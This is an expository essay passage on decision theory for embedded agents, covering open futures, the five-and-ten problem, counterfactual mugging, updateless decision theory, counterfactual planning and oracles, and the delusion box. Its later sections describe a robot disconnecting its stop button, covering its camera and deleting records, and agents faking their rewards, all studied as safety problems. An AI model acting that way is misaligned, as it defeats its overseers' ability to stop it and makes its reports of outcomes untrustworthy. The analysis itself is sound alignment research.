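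The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green named this marked branch the "thin red line" in 1994 and objected to it. Cariani and Santorio (2018), in *Will done Better*, explain why philosophers in this tradition reject the line. If the future is open, there is no fact yet about what will happen, so nobody is entitled to speak of "the" actual branch. Even if there is such a fact, a theory of what "will" means shouldn't have to assume it. The mark would also be of limited use to a planner, because if the robot drives over the bridge on the marked branch, the mark doesn't show what would have happened on the ferry.

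In 1970, Richmond Thomason proposed a rule that needs no marked branch. Under this rule, a claim about the future is true if it comes true on every branch, false if it fails on every branch, and neither true nor false otherwise. The table applies both views to claims made before noon, assuming that the marked branch is one where the company draws the fast boat.

| Claim | With a marked branch | Thomason's rule |
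|---|---|---|
| The ferry will run fast | true | neither true nor false |
| The ferry will run slow | false | neither true nor false |
| The ferry will run fast or slow | true | true |
| The ferry will cross in ten minutes | false | false |

Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, shows that very different theories of time can lead to Thomason's rule. In one theory, all the branches are equally real, as they are on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. In another, only the past and present exist, and the laws of nature permit several continuations. If the laws were deterministic, they would permit only one continuation, and every claim about the future could then be true or false under this second theory.

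### Credence in an open future

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The robot should apparently have a credence of 0.6 that the ferry will run fast, but Williams argues that anyone who is certain of Thomason's rule should have a credence of 0. He measures the inaccuracy of a credence b as |t − b|, where t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. Before noon, neither "the ferry will run fast" nor "the ferry will not run fast" is true, so the most accurate credence in each is 0. The claim that the ferry will either run fast or not is true, so the most accurate credence in it is 1.

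His other argument uses logic. Let p be the claim that the ferry will run fast, let G be the claim that p is not true, and let ρ be the agent's credence. If "p and G" were true, p would be both true and not true, so ρ(p and G) must be 0. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion should not exceed the total improbability of the premises. Since "p and G" follows from its two parts,

[1 − ρ(p)] + [1 − ρ(G)] ≥ 1 − ρ(p and G) = 1.

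An agent that is certain of G has ρ(G) = 1, which forces ρ(p) to be 0.

These credences produce nonsensical expected values. Williams compares a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with a bet that pays 1 if it lands tails at least once in those ten tosses. The bets should be worth about 0.001 and 0.999, but an agent with zero credence in both results values each at 0.

The expected time for the courier's ferry trip should be 0.6 · 20 + 0.4 · 60 = 36 minutes. If the score is minus the number of minutes, assigning zero credence to both ferry times gives the ferry 0 · (−20) + 0 · (−60) = 0, which beats the bridge's −42. If the owner instead scores each trip as 100 minus its minutes, the ferry still gets 0, but the bridge gets 58 and wins. The robot's choice depends on where the owner puts the zero of the scale, which is arbitrary in expected-utility theory.

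A defender of Thomason's rule could adopt another theory of belief. Dempster–Shafer theory, for example, lets an agent's degree of belief in "fast or slow" exceed the sum of its degrees of belief in "fast" and in "slow". But someone would then have to show that decision theory still works with such beliefs.

Williams also considers treating opinions about the future as beliefs about a fiction. The robot would believe that there is no fact about the ferry yet, but would plan according to the fiction that a single future exists. However, this fiction doesn't specify which boat sails. On David Lewis's account of fiction, "the ferry runs fast" is true in the fiction if the ferry would run fast supposing there were a single future. A single future with a slow ferry is just as close to reality as one with a fast ferry, so this conditional is false on Lewis's theory of conditionals and indeterminate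 on Robert Stalnaker's, which brings back the credence of 0. Williams therefore prefers to reject Thomason's truth-value gaps, though he thinks the future may still be indeterminate in some other sense.

Cariani and Santorio develop a view of this kind. In their example, Cynthia decides at random whether to wear a Warriors cap, a Giants cap or no cap tomorrow. The credence that she will wear the Warriors cap should be 1/3. Many linguists take "will" to mean something like "in all the best open futures", where "best" may mean most likely or most normal. If each choice happens in only some of the best futures, that reading gives each a credence of 0. It treats a bet that something will happen as a bet that it is inevitable, but a person can win the first bet and still lose the second.

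In their own theory, "will" selects a single world, the one that matches actual history. The claim that Cynthia will wear the Warriors cap is therefore true in exactly the worlds where she wears it, and those worlds have a total probability of 1/3. Likewise, a credence of 0.6 in a fast ferry is a credence of 0.6 that actual history includes a fast ferry, and the robot can compute expected utility as usual. Someone who thinks the future is open can accept all this and add that it is indeterminate which world the speaker is in.

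Cariani and Santorio assume that someone can have partial credence about an open future. They don't explain what a probability of 0.6 means if a fast ferry and a slow ferry lie on equally real branches. John MacFarlane, another philosopher of language, questions their use of "indeterminate". The word must mean more than "several futures are possible", because all the views he compares accept that much.

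Their theory also gives the wrong probability for some conditionals. "If Cynthia wears a cap, she will wear a Warriors cap" should have probability 1/2, but in a model with just three worlds of probability 1/3 each, no set of worlds has that probability. Planners usually avoid this problem because they use the probability of an outcome given an act, not the probability that a conditional is true.

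Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers cases where it is indeterminate, not merely unknown, which outcome an agent's act leads to. In his theory, a rational agent resolves the indeterminacy by an arbitrary, random choice, which constrains its later choices.

A planner doesn't need to settle this debate. It needs a probability for each history to compute an expected score, and whoever scores the result later needs one history to have happened by then. Neither task requires a marked branch at the time of the choice. But the planner needs probabilities for outcomes that are still open, and if Williams is right, Thomason's rule leaves it without them.

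### What an agent could do

Suppose the world is deterministic and the robot's program is part of it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask which actions such an agent "could have taken", given that it was always going to take exactly one.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, answers by describing a simple planner. The planner first labels the present state reachable. It assumes that it can perform each of its basic actions, so it also labels the states they lead to as reachable. It repeats this from each new state until it finds the goal. Someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can label Berkeley reachable without driving there.

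According to Yudkowsky, someone who says "I could get to Berkeley" is reporting this label, meaning that they have found actions that would get them there if they chose them. The label is part of the search, not the physical world. A planner has to work out the consequences of several actions before it can pick one, even if its code and inputs already determine which one it will pick. While it is searching, it can't know which of these actions it will take.

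The courier robot that minimises average time could take the bridge in this sense, although anyone who has read its code knows it will take the ferry. *Possibility and Could-ness* makes the same point about a man who will never choose to jump off a cliff. He could jump if he wanted to, even though it is physically impossible that he will. The essay distinguishes this sense of "could" from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability.

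One commenter objects that people never consider most of the things they could do, so "could" can't just refer to the options that the search lists. It might instead refer to everything the search could represent, but that definition uses "could" again. Another commenter argues that Mars could equally be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted", so the account explains nothing. But the robot differs from Mars because its comparison of routes is part of what causes it to take one.

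Yudkowsky's account explains why an agent in a deterministic world has several options to consider, but not how the agent should work out what would follow from an option it won't take.

### The five-and-ten problem

Jeffrey's formula weighs each result by its probability given the action, which means dividing by the probability of the action. If the agent knows it won't take action A, P(A) = 0 and the formula gives no value for A. An agent that uses logical proofs instead of probabilities gets an answer, but the answer may be bad.

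Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent knows its own source code and that of its world, a program that pays out whatever amount the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

"if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

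One would expect the agent to take $10, since no such proof should exist. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes $5. The reason is that a logical conditional, "if P then Q", counts as true whenever P is false. Let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get 5, and if I take $10, I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. A long enough search will find it.
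2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent then takes $5.
3. This makes S true. The agent gets 5, as the first half requires. The second half is true because the agent does not take $10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
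6. So S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The proof contains no logical error, and S is true of this agent. The agent's mistake is to treat S as information about what would happen if it took the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got.

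*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* simplifies the agent's rule to "if I can prove that I will take $5, I'll take $5". By Löb's theorem, an agent that follows this rule also takes $5, even though a proof that it will do something is no reason to do it.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is rigged, because it takes $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and $10 only by default. A fairer agent would search for any proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the action with the better proven outcome. In this simple world, it would take $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof can become much longer than the misleading one, so the agent finds the misleading proof first.

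The example matters to them because it shows that nobody has a satisfactory account of what it means for an agent to consider an action it won't take, even when everything else about the world is known. They don't predict that real machines will often fail this way. People somehow manage to consider such actions. Someone asked to imagine taking the $5 may think "I'd have to be blind", but will still see that it's the worse choice.

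### Attempts to repair the agent's reasoning

**Uncertainty about the action.** No machine can be completely sure what its hardware will do, so P(A) is never quite 0. But an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still construct the misleading proof for that case. Uncertainty can also make the agent's estimates worse. Suppose it takes $10 only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and the damage costs it $100. Its expected result given that it takes $10 is −$90, so it takes $5. The calculation is correct, but it combines the effect of taking $10 with the effect of the cosmic ray that would cause the agent to take it.

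**Deliberate exploration.** The agent can take each action at random with a small probability ε. After a few random attempts, it learns that taking $10 brings $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this with the "chicken rule" for agents that use proofs, under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take.

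Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. An applicant who concluded from this that stealing goes unpunished, and planned to steal, would not get the job. Exploration is also a poor method for an agent with only one history if trying one of the actions would destroy the agent.

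In **causal intervention**, the agent can model its world as a graph of causes and effects, cut the links between its action and the action's causes, and set the action directly. Setting the action to "take $10" then gives $10, whatever the agent will actually do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this requires a graph in which the action is a single node. A real machine's action arises from many transistors, and choosing it may have other effects, such as overheating the machine.

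Intervention also treats the agent as separate from its copies. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, a causal reasoner expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Many decision theorists think defecting is rational even here, because neither program's choice causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that someone who writes a program to play against its own copy should not want it to defect.

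In *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent asks what would happen to a substitute agent, identical to itself except that it takes the given action. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also has the agent compare versions of itself that are made to take each action. A version made to take $10 does take it, so the second half of S is no longer true by default. But replacing the agent's action while leaving the rest of the world unchanged is much like a causal intervention, so it has the same difficulty with copies.

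These problems did not arise in the earlier tables of the courier's options, because a designer wrote the tables from outside the robot's world. The designer could ask what each route leads to without asking what would make the robot take it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that most of the work is in separating the agent from its world this way, and an agent inside the world has to do that itself.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

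A prediction about other people can also affect what they do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map meant to show the final route of a road still under construction. If the builders see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, no map can be right. In other cases, more than one prediction would be right if it were made.

Suppose a rating agency publishes an estimate q of the probability that a company will default on its debts this year. If q is below one half, lenders renew the company's loans, and it defaults with probability 0.1. Otherwise they withdraw, and it defaults with probability 0.9. The agency wants an accurate forecast and measures its error as (q − y)², where y is 1 if the company defaults and 0 if it doesn't. If the actual probability of default is p, the average error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

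| Published forecast | Probability of default that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both confirm themselves and have the same average error, the lowest possible. They also have the same distribution of errors, 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the rest of the time. The instruction "be accurate about what happens" therefore doesn't determine which forecast the agency should publish, although the company is nine times as likely to default after one as after the other.

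Machine-learning researchers call the study of such cases performative prediction. They call a forecast stable if it is the best one for the outcomes that follow its publication, and optimal if no other forecast would have a lower average error, counting each forecast's effect on the outcomes. Here, both 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and optimal. An agency that starts with a forecast of 0.3 and updates it to match the default rate it observes will move to 0.1 and stay there. If it starts at 0.6, it will move to 0.9. In both cases its record will look excellent, so no one can tell from the record that a different forecast would have led to different outcomes.

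A small change to the example breaks the tie in favour of the future that is easier to predict, though no one cares about that difference. Suppose the company defaults with probability 0.97 after lenders withdraw. A forecast of 0.97 then has an average error of about 0.03, against 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1. An agency that minimises its error will therefore publish 0.97 and make the default almost certain.

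Now suppose that a gloomy forecast leads the government to rescue the company, so that it defaults with probability 0.9 if q is below one half and 0.1 otherwise. No forecast matches the probability of default that results from it. The optimal forecast is 0.5, with an average error of 0.25, even though the probability of default is then 0.1. An agency that wants the smallest error therefore has to publish a number it knows to be wrong. This can happen only because the probability of default jumps at one half. If it changed continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would match the resulting probability. For example, if the probability were 0.9 − 0.8q, a forecast of 0.5 would be right.

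The lenders also influence the result, because how they respond determines which forecasts would be accurate once published. If they renewed the loans whatever the agency published, only a forecast of 0.1 would be accurate. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about an agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour. The predictor can steer the agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true, but the agent decides how it would respond to each.

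If they don't, the agency needs a further aim, such as publishing whichever accurate forecast leads to fewer defaults. It would then publish 0.1, but it would also be choosing what happens to the company, which its clients may not have asked it to do. It could avoid that choice by estimating how likely the company would be to default if nobody saw the forecast. But once it publishes that estimate, people will see it, so the estimate will describe a future that won't happen.

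## Should an agent act for the sake of futures that will not happen?

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a choice in which a future that won't happen seems to give an agent a reason to act. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this to the agent and asks for the money.

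| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average before the toss | Average after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | **+$4,950** | −$100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Before the toss, paying would be the better policy even if the probability of heads were only slightly above 1 in 101, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100.

Both averages use the same history-level objective, the amount of money the agent ends up with, but they use different probabilities. An agent that first updates on the toss assigns probability 0 to every history with heads, so it refuses. An agent that applies the same objective to policies, using the probabilities from before the toss, pays. The instruction "get as much money as possible in the future that actually happens" therefore doesn't determine what the agent should do. The designer also has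 to specify when the agent calculates its expected score.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent learns about the game only after the toss, so it had no chance to sign a contract that would make it lose $1,000 for refusing to pay $100. It will never meet Omega again, so it can't gain from a reputation for paying. Nesov also assumes that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel branch of the universe in which a copy of the agent collects the $10,000.

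A reader of the post gives a more ordinary version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, at $100 each, and a friend buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and some readers would repay him. Others reply that repaying him is an investment in the friendship, and that he might have given you the prize even if you wouldn't have repaid him. Omega's offer differs in both respects, and paying Omega brings no benefit in the actual future.

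### When a plan and a later choice disagree

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each point of a decision tree, it still prefers to carry out the plan it preferred at the start. Allais's tickets show how an agent can fail this test without any predictor. Suppose someone draws one of the 100 tickets and announces only whether its number is above 34. The tree has two branches:

- Tickets 35–100 (probability 0.66): the agent receives £2,400 and has nothing to choose.
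- Tickets 1–34 (probability 0.34): the agent chooses between £2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays £2,500 unless the ticket is number 1.

Before the draw, planning to take the certain money guarantees £2,400, and planning to gamble gives the nearly certain prize. The cautious agent that weighted results by their rank values these plans at 2,400 and about 2,395, so it plans to take the certain money. Then it learns that the number is 34 or below. The gamble now pays with probability 33/34, so the agent values it at 2,500 · (33/34)^1.25, or about 2,408, and switches to the gamble, even though it had allowed for this announcement.

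In another tree, where tickets 35–100 pay nothing, the same agent plans to gamble and still wants to gamble when the time comes. The later choice is identical in the two trees, but the plans differ, so anyone with Allais's preferences who makes that choice the same way in both trees must abandon a plan in one of them. An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this. The value of its plan is 0.66 times the utility of the prize for tickets 35–100, plus 0.34 times the value of the later option, so the better option always makes the better plan.

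The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways of dealing with such trees. A naive agent starts the plan that looks best and ignores that it will change its mind, so it plans to take the certain money and ends up gambling. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choice and treats it as fixed. In the first tree it would pay nearly £5 to have someone remove the gamble, much as Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't stay with the sirens. A resolute agent takes the certain money because it planned to, even if it would now rather gamble.

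### Does only what can still happen count?

The economist Peter Hammond argues that a rational agent should never face this conflict. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) starts from a rule for behaviour in decision trees instead of preferences between lotteries. The rule must cover every finite tree. It must also prescribe the same behaviour in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were a whole tree. The third assumption, which Hammond calls consequentialism, is that only the consequences of behaviour matter, not the structure of the tree. Together these assumptions imply an ordering of lotteries that satisfies Independence, and adding a continuity assumption yields expected utility. Hammond first published the theorem in 1988, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*.

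*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) sets out the main step. Suppose an agent picks lottery p over lottery q. Now suppose it reaches the same choice only with probability α and otherwise receives lottery r. If only what can still happen counts, the agent ignores r and picks p again. If its behaviour also carries out the best plan, then the plan that leads to p must be at least as good as the plan that leads to q. This holds for any r and any α above 0, as Independence requires.

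Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, objects that agents who follow rival theories may revise a plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened. He describes the results of such revisions as mistakes that the agent could have foreseen, unlike ordinary bad luck. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

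Machina replies that an agent can be dynamically consistent without being a consequentialist in Hammond's sense. An agent that breaks Independence cares about how the possible results of a lottery combine. Requiring it to ignore the branches it didn't take assumes that it has no such concern. In Machina's view, as Gul and Lantto report it, a risk that didn't materialise is gone because the agent has borne it, but it is still relevant. In the first Allais tree, the agent that reaches the choice has just missed a 66 percent chance of £2,400, while in the other tree it has missed nothing. It can therefore carry out both plans, taking the certain money in the first tree and gambling in the other. For the same reason, the mother who tossed a coin for her children's treat doesn't need to toss again after it lands.

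This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open which past risks an agent may take into account. Gul and Lantto propose a limit. Suppose one of the best plans leads to lottery p, and the agent later faces a smaller set of the original options that still includes p. The agent can still choose p and has gained no new options, so p should remain an acceptable choice. They prove that this condition is equivalent to betweenness for a dynamically consistent agent that has continuous preferences and always prefers better odds of better prizes. Betweenness means that any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one.

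Betweenness permits some violations of Independence but not all. The rank-weighting agent violates Betweenness because it finds £1,000 for certain as good as an even chance of about £2,378, yet values a coin toss between the two at only about £942. The mother also violates it, since she prefers the toss to either outright gift. Gul and Lantto suggest that her case concerns fairness and may matter less to a theory of choice under uncertainty.

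Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defends, faces a different objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares acting against one's present preferences for the sake of an old plan to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. If the agent values keeping its commitments, its present preferences should already include that. If it can't depart from the plan, the decision tree is wrong to show a later choice.

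These arguments don't settle whether to pay Omega. An agent that cares only about its expected money satisfies Independence, yet its best policy before the toss is to pay after tails, and its best act after tails is to refuse. Hammond's theorem doesn't cover this case because his trees attach a consequence to each path of acts and chance events, while in the mugging the result of the heads path also depends on what the agent would do on the tails path. A consequentialist in Hammond's sense refuses after tails, since the only results still possible are losing $100 and no change. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to stick to, because it had never heard of the game before.

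### Choosing a policy before using the evidence

Under updateless decision theory, an agent acts on the plan it would have made in advance. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. Let f be a mapping that assigns an output to every possible input. Before it looks at its actual input, the algorithm computes

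EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all possible courses of events E,

where U(E) is the utility of E and M(f, E) is its probability if the algorithm implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest value. When it receives X, it returns f*(X). In the mugging, the input is "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100". Mappings that pay on this input are worth $4,950 and those that refuse are worth nothing, so the algorithm pays.

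An updateless agent still uses what it observes. The courier robot that reads the board at the quay can implement the mapping "ferry if fast, bridge if slow" and average 33 minutes. In problems like this, what happens after one input doesn't depend on the output the agent would give for another. The expected utility then splits into one term per input,

EU(f) = Σ P(X) · E[U | X, f(X)], summed over all inputs X,

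and the agent can maximise each term separately. That gives the same actions as updating on X and then choosing. The two methods come apart only when the result after one input depends on the agent's output for a different one, as it does when Omega predicts what the agent would do on tails.

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard theories, both refuse to pay. Yet agents that follow them would see the value of agreeing if offered the deal before the toss. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a program with this kind of inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. A program that expected to meet Omega could rewrite its code to make itself pay. This is some support for building an updateless agent in the first place, but it is weaker than it looks, because an agent that updates has a reason to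 bind itself only for tosses whose results it doesn't know yet.

### Paying real costs for unreal worlds

The main objection to updateless decision theory is that the agent knows the coin didn't land heads. It gives up $100 that it has for the sake of $10,000 that nobody will receive. Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* make the objection harder to dismiss by raising the stakes. In one version, Omega would have revealed how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and now asks the agent to murder 15 people. Some commenters say they would do it if they could trust Omega. Another answers that anyone who seems to face such an offer has more likely gone insane, but this reply drops the problem's assumption that the offer is real.

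Defenders reply by imagining that the coin landed heads. Omega says that it would have given the agent $10,000, but it predicted that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it had been disposed to pay. Before the toss, heads was as likely as being asked for $100, so the agent should want this disposition, which means actually paying when the coin lands tails.

An objector can grant that the disposition was worth $4,950 before the toss and still deny that paying is rational for an agent that knows how the coin landed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point against a related theory. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still thinks it is rational to take both,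 since this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. People who choose irrationally do better because the predictor rewards them for it. The objection is at least as strong in the mugging, where an agent that pays when asked always ends up poorer than one that refuses.

A symmetric version of the game gives the defenders less support than it seems to. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whichever side comes up, and one that always refuses gets nothing, so the paying policy now does better in the future that actually happens. But an agent that knows it would decide the same way on both sides can treat its own payment as evidence that it will get the $10,000. This reason to pay involves no concern for unreal worlds, so it doesn't carry over to the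 original game.

Defenders also have to say which probabilities the agent should use. One reader imagines a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 · (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 · p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that is talking to Omega knows which predictor it has met, but an updateless agent has to use the value of p from before the meeting. Defenders can reasonably say that this value depends on specific evidence and that nothing makes No-mega as likely as Omega. But the agent still needs a starting point that determines how much of its knowledge to set aside, and different starting points can give different answers.

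*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the same recommendations but describes them as "cooperating with your past self". This makes paying less strange, since people often keep agreements after the benefit has gone to someone else or failed to arrive. But Nesov's agent made no agreement. It can only cooperate with what its past self would have wanted, and the dispute is over whether it owes that self anything.

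For a designer who wants money, the answer depends on when they choose. Before the toss, they should write a program that pays, but if they could edit it after seeing tails, they would make it refuse.

### Planning in an altered world

An updateless agent gives weight to futures that were possible before it saw the evidence. Some designers go further and direct an agent's objective at a world that they know is not the real one, because this removes a reason for unwanted behaviour. Koen Holtman developed a general method, counterfactual planning, for hypothetical future machines with general intelligence. The agent works as follows:

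1. It learns a model of the real world from its observations.
2. It builds a second model from what it has learned, with a change that the designer has specified.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected score in the altered model.
4. It performs the first action of that policy in the real world, and then repeats the process.

One application is a stop button. Suppose the courier robot scores 10 for a delivery, and its owner has a 30 percent chance of pressing the button on the way, which ends the trip with a score of 0. The robot can disconnect the button's receiver, which lowers its score by 1. In the altered model, the button does nothing.

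| Action | Expected score in the accurate model | Expected score in the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the receiver connected | 0.7 · 10 = 7 | **10** |
| Disconnect it | 10 − 1 = **9** | 10 − 1 = 9 |

A robot that plans with the accurate model disconnects the receiver. The counterfactual planner leaves it connected, so the owner can still stop the real robot. This is a mistake when judged by the future that actually happens, because the robot averages 7 when it could have averaged 9. The designer accepts the lower average to keep the stop button working.

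The change removes the robot's direct incentive to prevent a stop, but not every reason to interfere with the button. If the receiver drained the battery and disconnecting it saved 2 points, the altered model would score disconnecting at 11 and leaving it alone at 10. The robot also doesn't prepare for being stopped. It may choose a one-lane bridge, where a stopped robot would block traffic, because it plans for a world in which nobody can stop it.

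The result holds only if the altered model differs from the real world in the right place. The designer must find the button's effect in whatever the agent has learned and cut every connection through which a stop would lower the score. The designer must also ensure that the agent keeps planning with this model. If the agent could replace its planning program with one that used the accurate model, the incentive would return.

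Another altered world ends after N steps. This removes the incentive to start any project that needs more than N steps to produce a net gain. Suppose the robot could spend five days building a faster vehicle, losing 1 a day, and would then gain 3 a day for as long as it worked. If its planning world ends after six days, the robot would lose 5 and gain 3, so it never starts. With seven days, it would gain 6, so it starts. The safeguard therefore works only if dangerous plans take more than N steps to produce a net gain. The real robot may work for years, but at every step it plans as if only N steps remained.

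### Answers that count only when nobody reads them

The rating agency's forecast could come true because lenders read it. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system designed to gain nothing from such effects. After the oracle answers, a random device decides whether anyone may read the answer. Suppose the device seals one answer in a hundred. A machine later scores the sealed answer's accuracy against what happened. People read the other 99 answers, and the oracle receives the same score for each of them, regardless of what it said or what happened next.

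Suppose the company would default with probability 0.2 if lenders saw no forecast. If the oracle's penalty is the squared error for a sealed answer and 0 for an answer that people read, its expected penalty for a forecast q is

0.01 · [(q − 0.2)² + 0.16].

This is lowest at q = 0.2. The default rate that follows publication doesn't appear in the formula, so the oracle has no incentive to choose a self-fulfilling forecast. Once lenders read 0.2, the default rate is 0.1, so the forecast is useful only if an error of 0.1 doesn't matter or if the reader wants to know what would happen without a forecast.

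Holtman's method and Armstrong's oracle change different parts of the expected score, Σ V(h) · Pr(h | π). Holtman's counterfactual planner keeps V but replaces the real probabilities with those of an altered world. Armstrong's oracle can keep accurate probabilities, but its V is constant over all histories in which someone reads the answer. This is still an ordinary history-level objective, even though it gives the oracle a reason to care only about the one percent of histories in which no one reads the answer.

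The result assumes that an answer can't affect its own score. The seal has to hold, since a leaked answer could influence the outcome that the machine scores. The answer also mustn't influence the random device. Finally, the oracle's objective has to be its score on the present question alone. If the objective is its total score over many questions, publishing a forecast of 0.97 today could raise that total, because lenders who read it may drive the company into default and make tomorrow's question about the company easy.

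The oracle must also answer before it can tell whether people will read the answer. If it knew that they would, every answer would get the same score and it would have no reason to give an accurate one. Like the agent that has seen the coin land tails, it would know that the only future in which its answer could affect its score won't happen.

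## How can an objective be tied to the outcome itself and not to a forecast or a score?

Armstrong's oracle relies on a machine to compare its sealed answers with what happened. Most agents need something similar because they have no direct access to outcomes. The courier robot's owner wants the parcel at the customer's door, but the robot has only a camera, a record of what it has seen and done, and a model of the world based on that record. A designer can write an objective about the camera's image, the robot's beliefs or the parcel itself.

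Suppose 90 percent of the robot's deliveries succeed. Instead of delivering a parcel, the robot could stick a photograph of a delivered one over the camera's lens, and it could then delete its record of having done so. The table gives the expected score that a robot with an accurate model would calculate for each plan before acting.

| Objective | Carry the parcel | Cover the lens | Cover the lens and delete the record |
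|---|---|---|---|
| The camera shows the parcel at the door | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot ends the day confident that the parcel is there | 0.9 | 0 | nearly 1 |
| The parcel is there | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The objectives about belief and about the parcel agree as long as the robot keeps a complete record and reasons correctly from it. For any claim A and possible evidence E,

Σ P(E) · P(A | E) = P(A), summed over all the evidence that may turn up,

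so a careful reasoner can't expect to become more confident just by looking. Deleting the record breaks this rule, and after that only the objective about the parcel still depends on the parcel. The robot has to use its model for that objective too, but it uses the model to predict where the parcel will be and not what it will later believe.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the world and an agent's sensors. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but part of each action the agent takes is a program that determines how the box alters what the agent sees.

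Their first agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and maximises its total reward. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that its world contains such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), which allows for a full reward at every step if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

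P > 1 / (2 − r).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs a probability above two thirds, rising to about 0.91 if it expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that confident.

An agent with a goal does the same if it judges success by its observations. Suppose success at step k is worth 2⁻ᵏ, actually reaching the goal takes five steps, and the box can display success in one. Using the box is worth P/2 and actually reaching the goal is worth 1/32, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/16. An agent that tries to predict its next observation programs the box to show something predictable. Of the paper's four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use the box constantly, since it can't learn about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

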